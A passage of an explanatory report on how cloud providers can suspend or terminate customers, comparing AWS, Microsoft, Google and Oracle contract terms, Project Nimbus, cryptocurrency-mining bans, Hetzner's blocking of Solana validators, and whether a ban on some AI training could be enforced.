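# Cloud Providers' Power to Cut Off Customers' Access to Computing

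## What is a cloud cutoff, and who can impose one?

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing, storage and related services from its own data centers. Its customers range from students with one small web server to banks, governments and companies that train AI models on thousands of specialized chips. Customers use these services over the internet, through software that the provider runs, so the provider can stop service remotely. A cutoff is any act by which a provider denies, suspends or ends a customer's access to its services.

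Most cutoffs are routine, with servers stopping because a card expired or a bill went unpaid. But providers have also cut customers off because a government required it or because they objected to what the customer was doing, and a few companies could do this to a large part of the economy. Businesses spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Three American providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, received 61 percent of that spending. The industry calls providers of this size hyperscalers.

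### The account and the system behind it

Renting compute, the processing power that a computing task consumes, usually starts with a web form. The customer gives a name, an email address and a means of payment, and the provider opens an account. AWS describes the account as a "formal business relationship" and as the container for everything the customer rents. Each account has a unique number, which is part of the formal name of every machine, database or file store in it. AWS can therefore act on everything a customer rents through the account, without searching its data centers for each item.

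Other providers organize customers' resources differently. Microsoft's basic unit is the subscription, which is part of a hierarchy. From the top down, the levels are management groups, subscriptions, resource groups and individual resources, and each inherits settings from the one above. Google divides a customer's work into projects, which draw on a billing account and can be grouped under an organization. A provider can act at any of these levels, so a cutoff can take down anything from a test server to a whole company's systems.

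Customers manage the resources they rent through a system that engineers call the control plane. In Azure, this system is Azure Resource Manager. It receives every request to create, change or delete a resource, and checks who is asking and what they have permission to do before forwarding the request. Engineers call the use of those resources the data plane. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives examples of each. Creating a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on the provider's hardware) or a file store is a control-plane operation, while logging in to the machine or reading the stored files is a data-plane operation.

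When Azure's control plane, the system customers use to manage their resources, is down, customers can still read and write their stored files, because those have their own internet address. So if a provider only locked a customer out of the management system, the customer's website would stay up and its staff could still query the database. To cut a customer off properly, the provider also has to stop the machines or refuse requests for the data.

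### What a suspension does

A suspension is a cutoff that the provider can reverse and that leaves the account and contract in place. According to Google Cloud, when Google suspends a project, it shuts down running work, locks out users and emails the project's owners instructions for an appeal.

Azure's equivalent, as Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* described it in 2024, is milder. Azure stops the customer's virtual machines, releases their temporary internet addresses and disables most other services, but it leaves storage read-only. The customer can still fetch or delete files but cannot add or change them. A business that could not copy out its data would temporarily lose its records as well as its servers.

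AWS seems to be one of the harsher providers. In *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, on AWS's question-and-answer site, David C explained that a suspended customer can reach neither stored data nor running machines, that AWS does not immediately delete either, and that charges continue to accrue. The answer uses "we" for AWS but does not give the writer's position, so it deserves a little less weight than the company's manuals. It is consistent with a support article in which AWS tells suspended customers that they cannot delete anything in the account and that support staff cannot do it for them. Together, the two sources imply that a suspended customer can keep paying for machines it cannot switch off.

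The data stays with the provider throughout, and in most cases a deletion deadline begins to run. The deadlines differ a great deal:

- Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it fully about 30 days later, though some stored files go much sooner.
- Azure permanently deletes a disabled subscription after somewhere between 1 and 90 days, depending on its type.
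- AWS gives a suspended customer 30 days to put matters right and then closes the account.

AWS's documents are inconsistent about when the closure becomes permanent. According to the support article, this happens 60 days after closure, and AWS then deletes the content. AWS's guide to closing an account gives the period as 90 days. A suspended customer therefore has either 90 or 120 days in total, and it would be risky to count on 120.

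Restoring access takes time even when the provider is willing. AWS and Microsoft warn that reactivation can take up to 24 hours after the customer has paid, and Google's customers may have to restart services manually.

A suspension can also look like a deletion to the customer. In May 2026 Google suspended the account of Railway, an American company that runs other companies' code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on Google Cloud. According to CNews' *Потому что может. Google без предупреждения отключил от своего облака гигантскую компанию* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by The Register, a Railway engineer said at first that everything the company kept at Google appeared to have been deleted. Google later said it had blocked the account. Providers do sometimes delete without any waiting period. CNews adds that in 2024 Google destroyed all the cloud infrastructure that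 the Australian pension fund UniSuper rented from it.

### Four acts that people call a cutoff

News reports tend to use "cut off" for several acts that leave the customer in very different positions.

A provider can refuse a new customer. This does the provider little harm and draws little notice, since the applicant has no data or running service there to lose. A provider can also refuse a particular use. For example, Google requires customers to get written approval before they mine cryptocurrency on its machines.

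A provider can disable one service, or part of a customer's resources, and leave the rest alone. Google can suspend a single project while the customer's other projects keep running, or suspend a person's access to Google Cloud while their Gmail keeps working. A partial cutoff may be an irritation for a customer with many projects, but it may be as bad as losing the account for a customer whose whole product depends on the disabled part.

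Suspending the whole account is the next most severe step, and terminating the contract is the last. After an AWS account is closed, its former user can sign in only to see bills, change account settings or contact support. Once the closure is permanent, AWS deletes the content and never reuses the account number. Customers can lose internet domain names registered through AWS before they lose their data, so a business could lose its web address in the second month and still recover its files in the third. AWS sends daily emails for up to five days, suspends the domain, and then either deletes it within 30 days or hands it back to the registrar, the company that holds the registration.

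A suspension can become a termination without a new decision by the provider. An AWS account closes if the customer does not resolve a suspension within 30 days. A customer who responds slowly, or argues with the wrong department, can therefore permanently lose an account that could have been restored.

### Where the decision comes from

Each of these acts can result from the provider's own judgment, a legal requirement, or an automated system that may be wrong. The customer's options for responding depend on the cause.

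If a cutoff is the provider's own choice, the customer can try to persuade the provider to reconsider, or can change its own conduct. When Google detects a breach of its acceptable-use policy (the list of things customers may not do with the service), it usually expects the project's owner to fix the problem at once and suspends the project if the owner does not. The contract gives Google this discretion.

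When the law requires a cutoff, appealing to the provider is of limited use, and the customer needs the government to change its decision or grant permission. Google says it sometimes disables a person's entire Google account, including email, photos and cloud projects, "as required by law". Sanctions are the best-known source of such requirements.

Automated cutoffs are the most ordinary kind. Microsoft disables a free trial after 30 days, and disables some other subscriptions for the rest of the billing period when they reach a spending limit, without anyone there judging the customer. Customers can usually restore access by paying, and AWS reactivates an account within minutes of a full payment by credit card. Cutoffs are harder to resolve when software flags a customer's conduct. Google uses algorithms to find projects that host malware, and its help pages tell customers who insist that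 their site has no phishing that a page can include deceptive material embedded from another site. An innocent customer can therefore be flagged, and then has to find a person who will review the case.

Mistakes can happen anywhere, including in a legal department that misidentifies a customer. Outsiders often cannot tell what caused a cutoff. When Google confirmed that it had blocked Railway, it did not at first explain why, so readers of the early reports could not have known whether a person, a rule or a bug was responsible. Any count of "political" cutoffs is therefore uncertain.

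### Who holds the power

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026 by company. These figures give the best current picture of who could cut off whom.

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | not in the top ten | 3% |
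| Anthropic | not in the top ten | 2% |

The cloud company CoreWeave and the software firm Salesforce also held 2 percent each. The three leaders kept their order. AWS lost three points and Google gained three, while the three leaders' combined share fell from 62 to 61 percent. The figures of 28, 21 and 14 percent that circulated in early 2026 match Synergy's count for the last quarter of 2025, as given in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

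Such numbers depend on who measures them. For the last quarter of 2025, the research firm Omdia put AWS at 32 percent, Azure at 22 and Google at 12, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026). Synergy counts rented infrastructure, the platforms on which customers build software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. For public cloud alone, Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gave the top three 67 percent. All of these figures are shares of revenue and don't measure who owns the chips. AI-specific services also made up only about a third of the revenue, so a company's rank is a rough guide at best to its hold over AI developers.

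Resellers, as well as hyperscalers, can cut off a customer's access. Many businesses buy their cloud services through a reseller, which Microsoft calls a partner. Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* allows partners to suspend or cancel a subscription at the customer's request, or for nonpayment or fraud. A business in a billing dispute with its reseller can therefore lose Azure without any decision by Microsoft. SoftwareOne, a large reseller, tells its customers that a suspended subscription is permanently deleted after 90 days. Google's resellers can disable billing on a customer's project, although Google does not give them access to the project itself.

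Software firms can also cut off their users, and some of these firms rent their own machines from a hyperscaler. When Google blocked Railway, Railway's customers got errors, could not log in and could not open their control panel, though Google had no dispute with them. So even a company that reads its own contract closely can lose service because of a provider with which it has no contract.

Neoclouds are smaller providers that specialize in renting out the graphics chips used for AI. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) names CoreWeave as the leader of the group, and Synergy counted nine neoclouds among the forty largest cloud providers by mid-2026. AI laboratories now sell cloud services too. Anthropic's 2 percent and OpenAI's roughly 1 percent of the market come from the platforms through which other companies use their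 models. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, describes the laboratories and neoclouds as both partners and competitors of the big providers. Each new seller gives AI developers another place to go if a provider refuses them, but a business that builds on a laboratory's model can also be cut off by that laboratory.

A government can act through any of these companies without owning data centers, as long as it has legal authority over the provider or the place where the provider's data centers are. AWS, Microsoft and Google are all headquartered in the United States, so the US government has legal authority over companies with 61 percent of the market, wherever their customers are. EFE's *Empresas aumentan inversión en infraestructura nube por IA en 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that the United States and China also hold most of the cloud zones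 (separate groups of data centers) equipped for AI. Emerging economies have 17 percent.

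## What do cloud contracts allow a provider to do?

A provider usually has the right to cut off a customer because the customer agreed to it when opening the account. Most customers accept the provider's standard agreement without negotiating. That agreement determines when the provider can stop service, what happens to the customer's data and how much the provider might owe for a mistake.

The standard agreements of the four largest American providers vary in age. AWS (2026) last revised its Customer Agreement on June 1. Google Cloud (2026) published new terms on the same day and has revised them twice since. Microsoft still posts an Online Subscription Agreement from March 2019 but also has a newer contract, the Microsoft Customer Agreement. An Azure customer's terms depend on which one it accepted. The Oracle (2023) terms below are for customers in the Bahamas.

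| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk; possible harm, liability or fraud; material breach; nonpayment; insolvency | Risk of unauthorized access to data; unanswered infringement claim; nonpayment; breach of any term | Policy violation; threat to services or other customers; suspected intrusion; legal requirement; breach of listed restrictions; late payment or payment risk | Significant threat to services; illegal use; policy violation; false account details or refused payment |
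| Notice before suspension | Can take effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Yes, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once; 30 days for nonpayment | 24 hours to correct a policy violation; otherwise none | When reasonably practicable and lawful |
| Termination without cause | 30 days' notice | No clause for paid subscriptions | 30 days' notice | No clause |
| Time to retrieve data | 30 days if all bills are paid; none after termination for cause | None if the customer has not resolved a suspension after 60 days | Access ends with the contract, unless the order says otherwise | Throughout a suspension, then for a period set in the service documents |
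| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Changes to the terms | At any time, effective on posting | At each renewal, which is monthly for pay-as-you-go | 30 days after posting; at once for new features or legal reasons | New agreement with each order |

The Google entries on termination without cause, data and damages come from a 2025 version of Google Cloud's terms. According to Google Cloud's (2026) public change log, a later revision extended the damages cap to Workspace, Google's office software. The log does not mention a new amount.

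### How much proof a provider needs

AWS may suspend a customer immediately if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer's use "could" harm its systems, expose it or anyone else to liability, or be fraudulent. "Could" is a very low bar, because the harm, liability or fraud need only be possible. For example, if a competitor's lawyer wrote to AWS alleging that a customer's online shop sells counterfeit handbags, AWS would not have to find out whether the handbags are fake before suspending the customer, because the competitor could sue both the customer and AWS.

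The word "reasonably" gives the customer some protection. An arbitrator can ask whether a sensible company with the same information would have reached the same conclusion, so AWS would struggle to defend a suspension based on a letter about a different shop. But an innocent customer can still lose if AWS's reasoning was sound at the time.

Google's emergency power is slightly narrower. Google must reasonably believe that suspension "is needed" to protect its services or other customers, which is harder to show than a possibility of harm. Oracle's power is broader because Oracle may suspend if "we believe" that the customer has violated its policy, without the word "reasonably". A court might still expect the belief to be honest, but that standard is fairly easy to meet.

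Some grounds for suspension depend on what the customer actually did. Google may suspend immediately if the customer "is in breach" of a list of restrictions, and Microsoft may suspend if the customer does "not abide by" the acceptable-use policy. Read literally, these terms would give Google or Microsoft no right to suspend on these grounds if it had the facts wrong, while AWS could still suspend if its mistake was reasonable. This difference may matter more to an innocent customer than any of the notice periods.

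None of the four suspension clauses requires the provider to prove a breach to anyone before acting. A customer who disagrees has to bring a claim, and in civil cases the claimant normally has to prove that the other side broke the contract. The customer could argue that the provider should have to prove the suspension clause's conditions were met, since the provider is relying on it. The clauses don't specify who has the burden of proof. Either way, the customer starts at a disadvantage because the provider holds the complaint, the logs and the internal emails.

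AWS and Google can also suspend a customer because of what its users do, so a company that runs a discussion forum can lose service over a post that none of its staff has seen. Google requires customers who mainly host other people's content to publish rules, provide a way to report violations and deal with reports promptly.

The list of things that can trigger a suspension is growing. Since October 2026, Google's restrictions have also covered what customers do with AI agents, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google can immediately suspend a customer that breaches these restrictions, so a customer could lose service over something its own software did. Some products also have their own rules. Microsoft, for example, forbids US police departments to use Azure's facial recognition, and a customer that breaks that rule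 risks immediate suspension.

Google could already suspend a customer for any late payment. In September 2026, it added the power to suspend customers who pay by methods such as bank transfer if it reasonably determines that they might not pay, even if no bill is overdue. ConductAtlas (2026) compares the old and new wording.

### Ending the contract

AWS and Google can each end a customer's contract without cause on 30 days' notice. Microsoft's 2019 agreement does not allow this for paid subscriptions, although Microsoft can end a free trial at any time. Oracle commits to providing the service for the length of the order, and can end an order early mainly because of a breach or a claim that the service infringes someone's intellectual property.

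If a provider accuses a customer of a breach, the customer usually has 30 days to fix it, but the exceptions are broad. AWS may end the contract if a suspension goes unresolved for 30 days. It may also terminate immediately if the underlying problem cannot be fixed, if it loses a supplier whose technology it uses, or to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which are much weaker than court orders. Google's 2025 clause required Google to reasonably believe that continuing the service would break the law, or that the customer had violated export or bribery laws.

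In September 2026 Google added its own exception for breaches that it reasonably determines the customer cannot cure. The exception applies only to the customer's breaches, so Google still has 30 days to correct any breach it commits.

A provider can take a customer offline from the first day under the suspension clause, even though the customer thought it had the 30 days that apply to termination. The social network Parler based part of its 2021 contract claim against AWS on that distinction.

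A customer terminated for cause may also lose the right to retrieve its data. AWS promises to keep a former customer's content for 30 days and to let the customer retrieve it once it has paid what it owes, but neither promise applies if AWS ended the contract for cause or to satisfy a government. AWS's help pages describe longer periods before deletion, but the agreement gives no retrieval right to a customer accused of a breach. Microsoft may delete all of a customer's data "without any retention period" if the customer has not resolved a suspension after 60 days.

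Oracle has the most generous terms on access to data during a suspension. It promises to keep the customer's data available throughout, as it stood on the day the suspension began. But if Oracle terminates an order because of the customer's breach, the customer must pay everything still owed on that order within 30 days. A company two months into a three-year order would owe the other 34 months for a service it could no longer use.

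### A wrong accusation on a Monday

A hypothetical small American software company pays its provider $10,000 a month and has never paid late. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the provider's abuse team mistakenly decides that one of the company's servers hosts a page that steals passwords. The page belongs to someone else. The company is offline for a week, loses $500,000 in sales, and spends $30,000 on contractors who move its systems elsewhere in a hurry.

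Service could stop that same Monday under any of the four contracts. AWS only has to give notice, and an email counts as received when AWS sends it, even if it never arrives, so the company could be offline at 9:01. Oracle must give advance warning only where that is reasonably practicable, and Microsoft can skip the warning if it reasonably believes it must act immediately. A page that is stealing passwords would give either provider a very strong reason to act quickly.

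Google seems to offer more time. If a customer violates the acceptable-use policy (AUP), Google asks it to correct the violation and may suspend the service if it has not done so within 24 hours, in this case by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. But Google's list of restrictions also includes use "in violation of the AUP", and Google may suspend service immediately for a breach of those restrictions. The 24 hours are therefore closer to a usual practice than a guarantee. They would not help this company much, since it has nothing to correct and would have to spend the time reaching someone at Google and persuading them of that.

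If they don't accept the customer's explanation, AWS may terminate the contract 30 days after the suspension, and Microsoft may terminate it and delete the customer's data after 60 days. Microsoft may also terminate a subscription that it has suspended more than twice in 12 months, and the clause makes no exception for suspensions Microsoft made by mistake.

The company's losses come to $530,000, plus about $2,300 in fees for a week without service. All four contracts exclude liability for lost revenue, so the company can't recover $500,000 of this, whatever the provider did. That leaves a claim of about $32,000, which is below the cap of 12 months' fees ($120,000 in this case).

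The company may not get the $32,000 either. If AWS's mistake was reasonable, AWS acted within its rights and owes nothing. It also gives no service credits (partial refunds for outages) for suspensions. If the mistake was unreasonable, AWS can still rely on a clause excluding liability for "unavailability of the services", and it would probably argue that this covers the contractors' bill too. Oracle would have a good defense if its staff honestly believed the accusation.

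The company seems to have a better chance against Google or Microsoft, if they relied on a breach that never happened. Google would have a defense if it also reasonably believed that it needed to suspend the company to protect other customers. Microsoft could argue for a lower cap on its liability. A new agreement replaces the old one at every renewal, and pay-as-you-go subscriptions renew monthly, so the amount paid "under this agreement" might be a single month's $10,000.

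A customer's rights can depend on where it is based. AWS's liability exclusions and cap do not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct for customers in the European Union, so one that could prove either might also claim its lost sales. Some laws also entitle customers to notice, even if the contract says otherwise.

An order to restore service would help the company far more than damages. Google's 2025 terms preserve each side's right to ask a court for one, and an AWS arbitrator can grant one, but getting one quickly is difficult. An American customer of AWS must send a letter to AWS's registered agent in Washington State before starting arbitration, and must then proceed alone because AWS's agreement rules out class actions. Google's customers must go to court in Santa Clara County, California, and Microsoft's in the State of Washington. Many companies would decide that a $32,000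 claim was too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Changing the rules

AWS can change its customer agreement at any time by posting a new version on its website, and it treats continued use as consent. The new terms apply as soon as they are posted, so a customer may be bound by terms it hasn't read. A business with servers running can't realistically stop using the service while its lawyers review the changes. AWS does give Australian small businesses at least 30 days' notice by email of changes that it considers materially harmful to them.

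Google's main terms had six dated versions in 2026, the latest from October 12. Most of the changes were trivial, such as renaming a product, but the September 2026 changes to payment and termination were not. An earlier change, from October 2025, helped customers by removing Google's right to terminate because of insolvency. Google generally gives cloud customers 30 days before a material change takes effect, which is enough time to object but rarely enough to move to another provider.

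Microsoft gives more protection to customers who commit to a year, because new terms apply only when the subscription renews. Pay-as-you-go customers renew monthly and get whatever terms Microsoft has posted by then. Oracle's agreement lasts as long as the order it came with. During that time, Oracle may update its services and their specifications, but not in a way that materially reduces performance, security or availability.

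### Terms for customers with bargaining power

Large customers can sign a different contract. Google's online terms do not apply to a customer who has signed an offline version, and under the 2025 text an order form overrides most of the standard agreement. Both sides must sign any other amendment. The AWS agreement voids any conditions a customer attaches to a purchase order, so a customer who wants a longer notice period has to get AWS to agree to it in a separate contract.

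Governments have the most leverage, because they buy in bulk and often have procurement rules that a supplier must accept to bid. Google's 2025 terms omit the usual choice of California law and courts when the customer is an American city, county or state. British public bodies can buy through framework agreements, which set common terms in advance for many purchases. Contracts Finder's *RM6292 Order Form* (2024), for example, has a fixed first term of 12 months with up to two extensions, and requires the supplier to follow the framework's rules when it brings in a new subcontractor to process data.

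A fixed term helps protect a customer against termination without cause, but it doesn't limit suspension unless the customer also negotiates the suspension clause. Few customers can expect a provider to give up the power to stop an attack or a fraud. Israel received the most far-reaching concession reported.

### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a contract, reportedly worth $1.2 billion, under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government and its military since 2021. The contract is not public, but in October 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described its terms based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents and interviews with people familiar with the negotiations.

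According to their account, Google and Amazon may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access to their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israel may use the services largely as it likes, as long as it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would press the companies to withdraw over the treatment of Palestinians. Microsoft was under no such restriction when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025.

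The reporters also described a secret signal. If a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would pay the Israeli government an amount based on the telephone code of the court's country. An American order (+1) meant 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (+39) meant 3,900. If the order prohibited even that signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels, so Israel would know there had been an order but not which country it came from.

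Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Google said its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern the Nimbus contract, and that suggestions to the contrary were false. Amazon said it had a rigorous process for responding to lawful orders and no procedure for getting around its duty to keep them confidential. The Israeli finance ministry said the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law was baseless, and declined to disclose the commercial terms.

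Google's reply is hard to reconcile with the leaked account, but both could be true, because a contract can apply the usual policy and still remove the usual penalty for breaking it. The ban on cutting Israel off is better supported than the secret payments, since a finance ministry lawyer said publicly in 2021 that the tender rules would not let the companies shut down service in response to a boycott. Outsiders cannot check what exceptions the contract contains without seeing it. The contract could not have authorized Google or Amazon to keep serving a customer after American law forbade it.

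## Why do providers ban whole kinds of computing, such as cryptocurrency mining?

Most grounds for suspension in a cloud contract concern harm, lawbreaking or unpaid bills. Providers also refuse some legal work, and cryptocurrency mining is the best-known case. Miners' computers race to guess a number, and the winning miner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and receives new coins. Every guess has the same tiny chance of winning, so a miner's expected income depends on its share of all the guesses.

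### The rules in 2026

AWS and Microsoft now ban mining outright. So does Hetzner, a large German hosting company. Google still allows it with written approval.

| | Rule at the end of 2022 | Rule in 2026 | What the provider may do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Written approval needed | Written approval needed | Suspend immediately |
| Microsoft | Written approval needed | Banned | Suspend, after reasonable notice unless it believes it must act at once |
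| AWS | Banned on free offers | Banned | Remove the material after two business days, or at once if it threatens the service; suspend |
| Hetzner | Banned | Banned | Block the server, as it did in 2022 |

The two American bans started out narrower. CoinDesk's *Microsoft Bans Crypto Mining on Its Online Services Without Permission* (2022) reported that on December 1, 2022, Microsoft began requiring written approval for mining, and that AWS banned mining during its 12-month free trial. Microsoft's new terms apply only at renewal, so a customer could temporarily hold several licenses with different mining rules, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users*.

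Microsoft (2024) still offered approval for mining in its terms of August 2024. Microsoft's *Product Terms* (2026), the edition of April 2026, does not, and its list of changes since May 2025 does not mention mining. Microsoft therefore either removed the option before May 2025 or left the change off the list. AWS had banned mining on free offers since at least 2018, and by August 2025 it required every customer to get written approval for mining. Its terms of May 11, 2026 no longer offer approval.

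### What mining earns on a rented machine

Anyone can mine, and the number of coins on offer does not increase when more people join. New miners therefore keep joining until the reward barely covers the costs of the least efficient ones. The miners who survive tend to own specialized chips and buy cheap electricity. Someone who rents a general-purpose machine pays for the provider's buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity.

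Suppose a machine rents for $1 an hour and earns 5 cents an hour by mining. These numbers are invented, and the real gap changes with coin prices and hardware. A customer who pays the bill loses 95 cents an hour. Even a customer who expects the coin to rise in value would do better to buy it, since a dollar spent on renting the machine yields only 5 cents' worth of coins.

Mining on cloud machines is profitable for a thief, who doesn't pay for them. Someone who hijacks a company's account and runs 1,000 machines for a 48-hour weekend mines $2,400 worth of coins and leaves the company a bill for $48,000, or $20 for every dollar mined. Under Google Cloud's terms, a customer is responsible for any use of its account, so the victim initially owes the money. If the thief used a stolen credit card instead, the provider would probably bear the loss once the cardholder disputed the charge.

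Free credits work in much the same way. AWS gives new customers $100 in credits, which at these prices would mine $5 worth of coins. That is too little to be worth most people's time, but a person with 1,000 false identities could collect $5,000 while using $100,000 of computing at list prices. AWS allows each customer only one set of credits and bans using promotional credits for mining. *GCPのFree Trialでは暗号通貨の採掘が禁止されている* (2017) ("GCP's free trial forbids mining cryptocurrency"), by a Japanese developer, quotes a similar ban from Google. The developer pointed out that there are many other ways to waste free computing, and guessed that Google named mining because too many users were doing it to ignore.

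### Fraud, strain or both

Google's security team reported in September 2022 that attackers were mining cryptocurrency in 65 percent of cases involving compromised cloud accounts, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. For judging the ban, it would be more useful to know what share of miners use hijacked accounts, which the 65 percent figure does not show. The economics suggest that this share is high, at least on machines that customers rent by the hour.

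Microsoft gave fraud as one reason for its 2022 rule. It also argued that mining can disrupt service for other customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft bans crypto mining on its online services*. This is plausible because providers often put several customers on one physical machine and count on them not all being busy at once, while a miner is busy all day. But weather simulations also keep processors fully busy, and the large providers welcome that business. Heavy use seems a weak reason for a ban by a company that charges by the hour, since it brings in more money.

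Hardware wear is a better reason to ban mining when a provider charges a flat monthly price, because the customer can keep the coins while the provider pays to replace the worn-out parts. Hetzner banned mining on its storage service after the arrival of Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards disk space instead of processing. TechRadar's *This top cloud hosting provider has banned cryptomining* describes a sudden rise in orders for Hetzner's servers with large disks, and the company's fear that Chia would wear out its drives and raise its maintenance costs. Those customers were apparently paying, so Chia is an exception to the rule that people who pay the bill seldom mine.

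Nitrado, another hosting company, comes closest to a rule based only on strain. It forbids mining "or similar proof-of-work calculations" that exceed average processor use, so the rule depends on load as well as purpose.

A total ban also lets a provider stop any mining it finds without first working out whether the customer or an intruder is responsible. If some customers have permission to mine, it has to work that out. This may be why AWS and Microsoft no longer allow mining with approval, though neither gives a reason in its terms.

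### Other lawful work that providers refuse

Providers also ban uses other than mining. Google Cloud generally does not let customers run a telephone service that connects to the public network, or handle material that falls under the US arms-export rules known as ITAR. The German host myLoc's *Terms of service for products* bans mining and Tor exit nodes, which are machines that pass anonymous users' traffic on to the open internet. myLoc treats these uses as deliberate violations and blocks service immediately without notice. Nitrado bans file-sharing services, and Hetzner forbids customers to scan other people's networks.

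Providers probably ban most of these uses to avoid trouble for themselves. A telephone service may need licenses, and complaints about a Tor user's behavior go to whoever owns the exit node's internet address. Losing a few customers costs a provider less than hiring people to deal with the complaints.

Some newer bans protect the provider's own products. Between April and June 2026, Microsoft added a ban on using its online services "to replicate product functionality" to its acceptable-use policy. The policy does not define the phrase. Read literally, it could cover a small firm that builds an email service on Azure, since Microsoft sells email too. Microsoft probably means to stop customers from copying its software, but it could cite the wording against many competitors.

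### Hetzner and the Solana validators

In August 2022, Hetzner wrote on its Reddit forum that its terms banned cryptocurrency mining and trading, and even running a single node, which is a computer that keeps a copy of a cryptocurrency's ledger. The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022) reported that Hetzner was still discussing what to do about customers who ran nodes.

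On November 2 Hetzner blocked the servers of customers who ran Solana, a different cryptocurrency. Solana's validators, the computers that keep its ledger, do not mine in the ordinary sense of racing to guess numbers. They vote on transactions, and each validator's vote is weighted by how much of the coin its owners have staked behind it. Hetzner's present rule forbids "applications that are used to mine crypto currencies", which most people would not take to include a validator. Hetzner had at least warned customers in its August statement that it read its terms more broadly.

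Hetzner locked one validator's account and told the validator to remove all Solana activity if it wanted the account unlocked, according to CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach*.

More than 1,000 validators went offline when Hetzner blocked access to Solana servers. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* put their share of the network's stake at 22 percent, while Solana Foundation (2023), the body that supports the network, later put it at 20 percent. ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers* quotes a Google Cloud developer, Sam Padilla, who said Hetzner hosted 40 percent of all validators by number. If these figures are right, the average validator at Hetzner had much less stake than the average validator elsewhere.

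That probably spared the network some trouble, because Solana needs validators with two-thirds of the stake to agree before it can confirm transactions, and about 78 percent remained. If Hetzner's customers had held 40 percent of the stake as well, Solana would have stopped confirming transactions. The Block found no outage on Solana's status page. ForkLog reported that only 3.39 percent of the stake was still offline when its article was written, and the Solana Foundation says that nearly all the affected validators were running in other data centers within a few days. The foundation has an interest in making its network look reliable, and ForkLog's figure only partly supports its claim, because coin owners could also move their stake to validators elsewhere, as Solana Labs co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko urged.

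Moving was unusually easy for the validators because thousands of other computers held the same ledger. An operator needed a new server and its own keys, but had little data to recover from Hetzner. Solana kept running elsewhere after Hetzner removed it from its machines. The Block's report mentions no similar action against Ethereum nodes, although the August statement covered them and Hetzner still hosted about 12 percent of them.

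### Would a ban on a class of AI training work as well?

A provider that wanted to refuse a particular class of AI training, the computation that builds a model, would have to define that class. A limit on size, such as a maximum number of calculations per training run, would be about as clear as a ban on mining. A ban on training models that could do certain things, such as break into computer systems, would be much harder to apply, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it.

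Microsoft already has a narrow ban of this sort, which forbids customers from using its generative AI services to produce data for the "express purpose" of training models with "substantially similar functionality" to Microsoft's own. The same generated answers could be allowed in a customer-service tool but forbidden in a training set, so Microsoft has to find out how the customer used them. A provider that bans mining doesn't need to know how the output is used, because the computation itself is forbidden.

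Mining is also easier to recognize than a forbidden training run. Mining programs are well known and must keep sending their guesses to outside computers, which gives a detector something to look for. In 2023, Google said it would reimburse customers for up to $1 million in unauthorized mining costs if they enrolled in the premium tier of its security service. Weiss (2023) quotes a Google director who was confident that the service's detection tools could prevent mining. The director was promoting a product, but Google had backed the claim with money. A very large training run is also conspicuous, because it uses thousands of chips for weeks and the bill is enormous. A provider could therefore enforce a size limit fairly well, at least against a customer who did not split the run among several accounts. It would have far more trouble telling a forbidden run from a permitted one of the same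 size.

Victims also help enforce mining bans, because a company that finds $48,000 of mining on its bill will complain to the provider. A developer who rents chips for a forbidden training run has no reason to complain, and anyone the model might harm would not know about the run.

The biggest difference between banning mining and banning a class of AI training is money. A mining ban costs a large provider almost nothing, because hardly any honest customer would mine at its prices, and it saves the provider from unpaid bills. AI developers do pay, and AI-specific services brought in roughly $56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy. A ban on one class of training would put only part of that at risk, since the total also covers running finished models. But a limit on the size of training runs would affect customers with some of the largest contracts, and a rival provider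 could take them on, as other data centers took on Solana's validators.

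## When have providers dropped customers by their own choice?

Hetzner removed the Solana validators under a rule against a type of computing. Providers have also dropped individual customers over what those customers published or did, usually while outsiders were demanding it. The three best-known cases all involve AWS.

### WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, began releasing a large collection of American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its site with traffic and knocked it off its main host, so WikiLeaks moved to AWS, which was big enough to absorb the attacks. The site stayed on AWS for only a few days.

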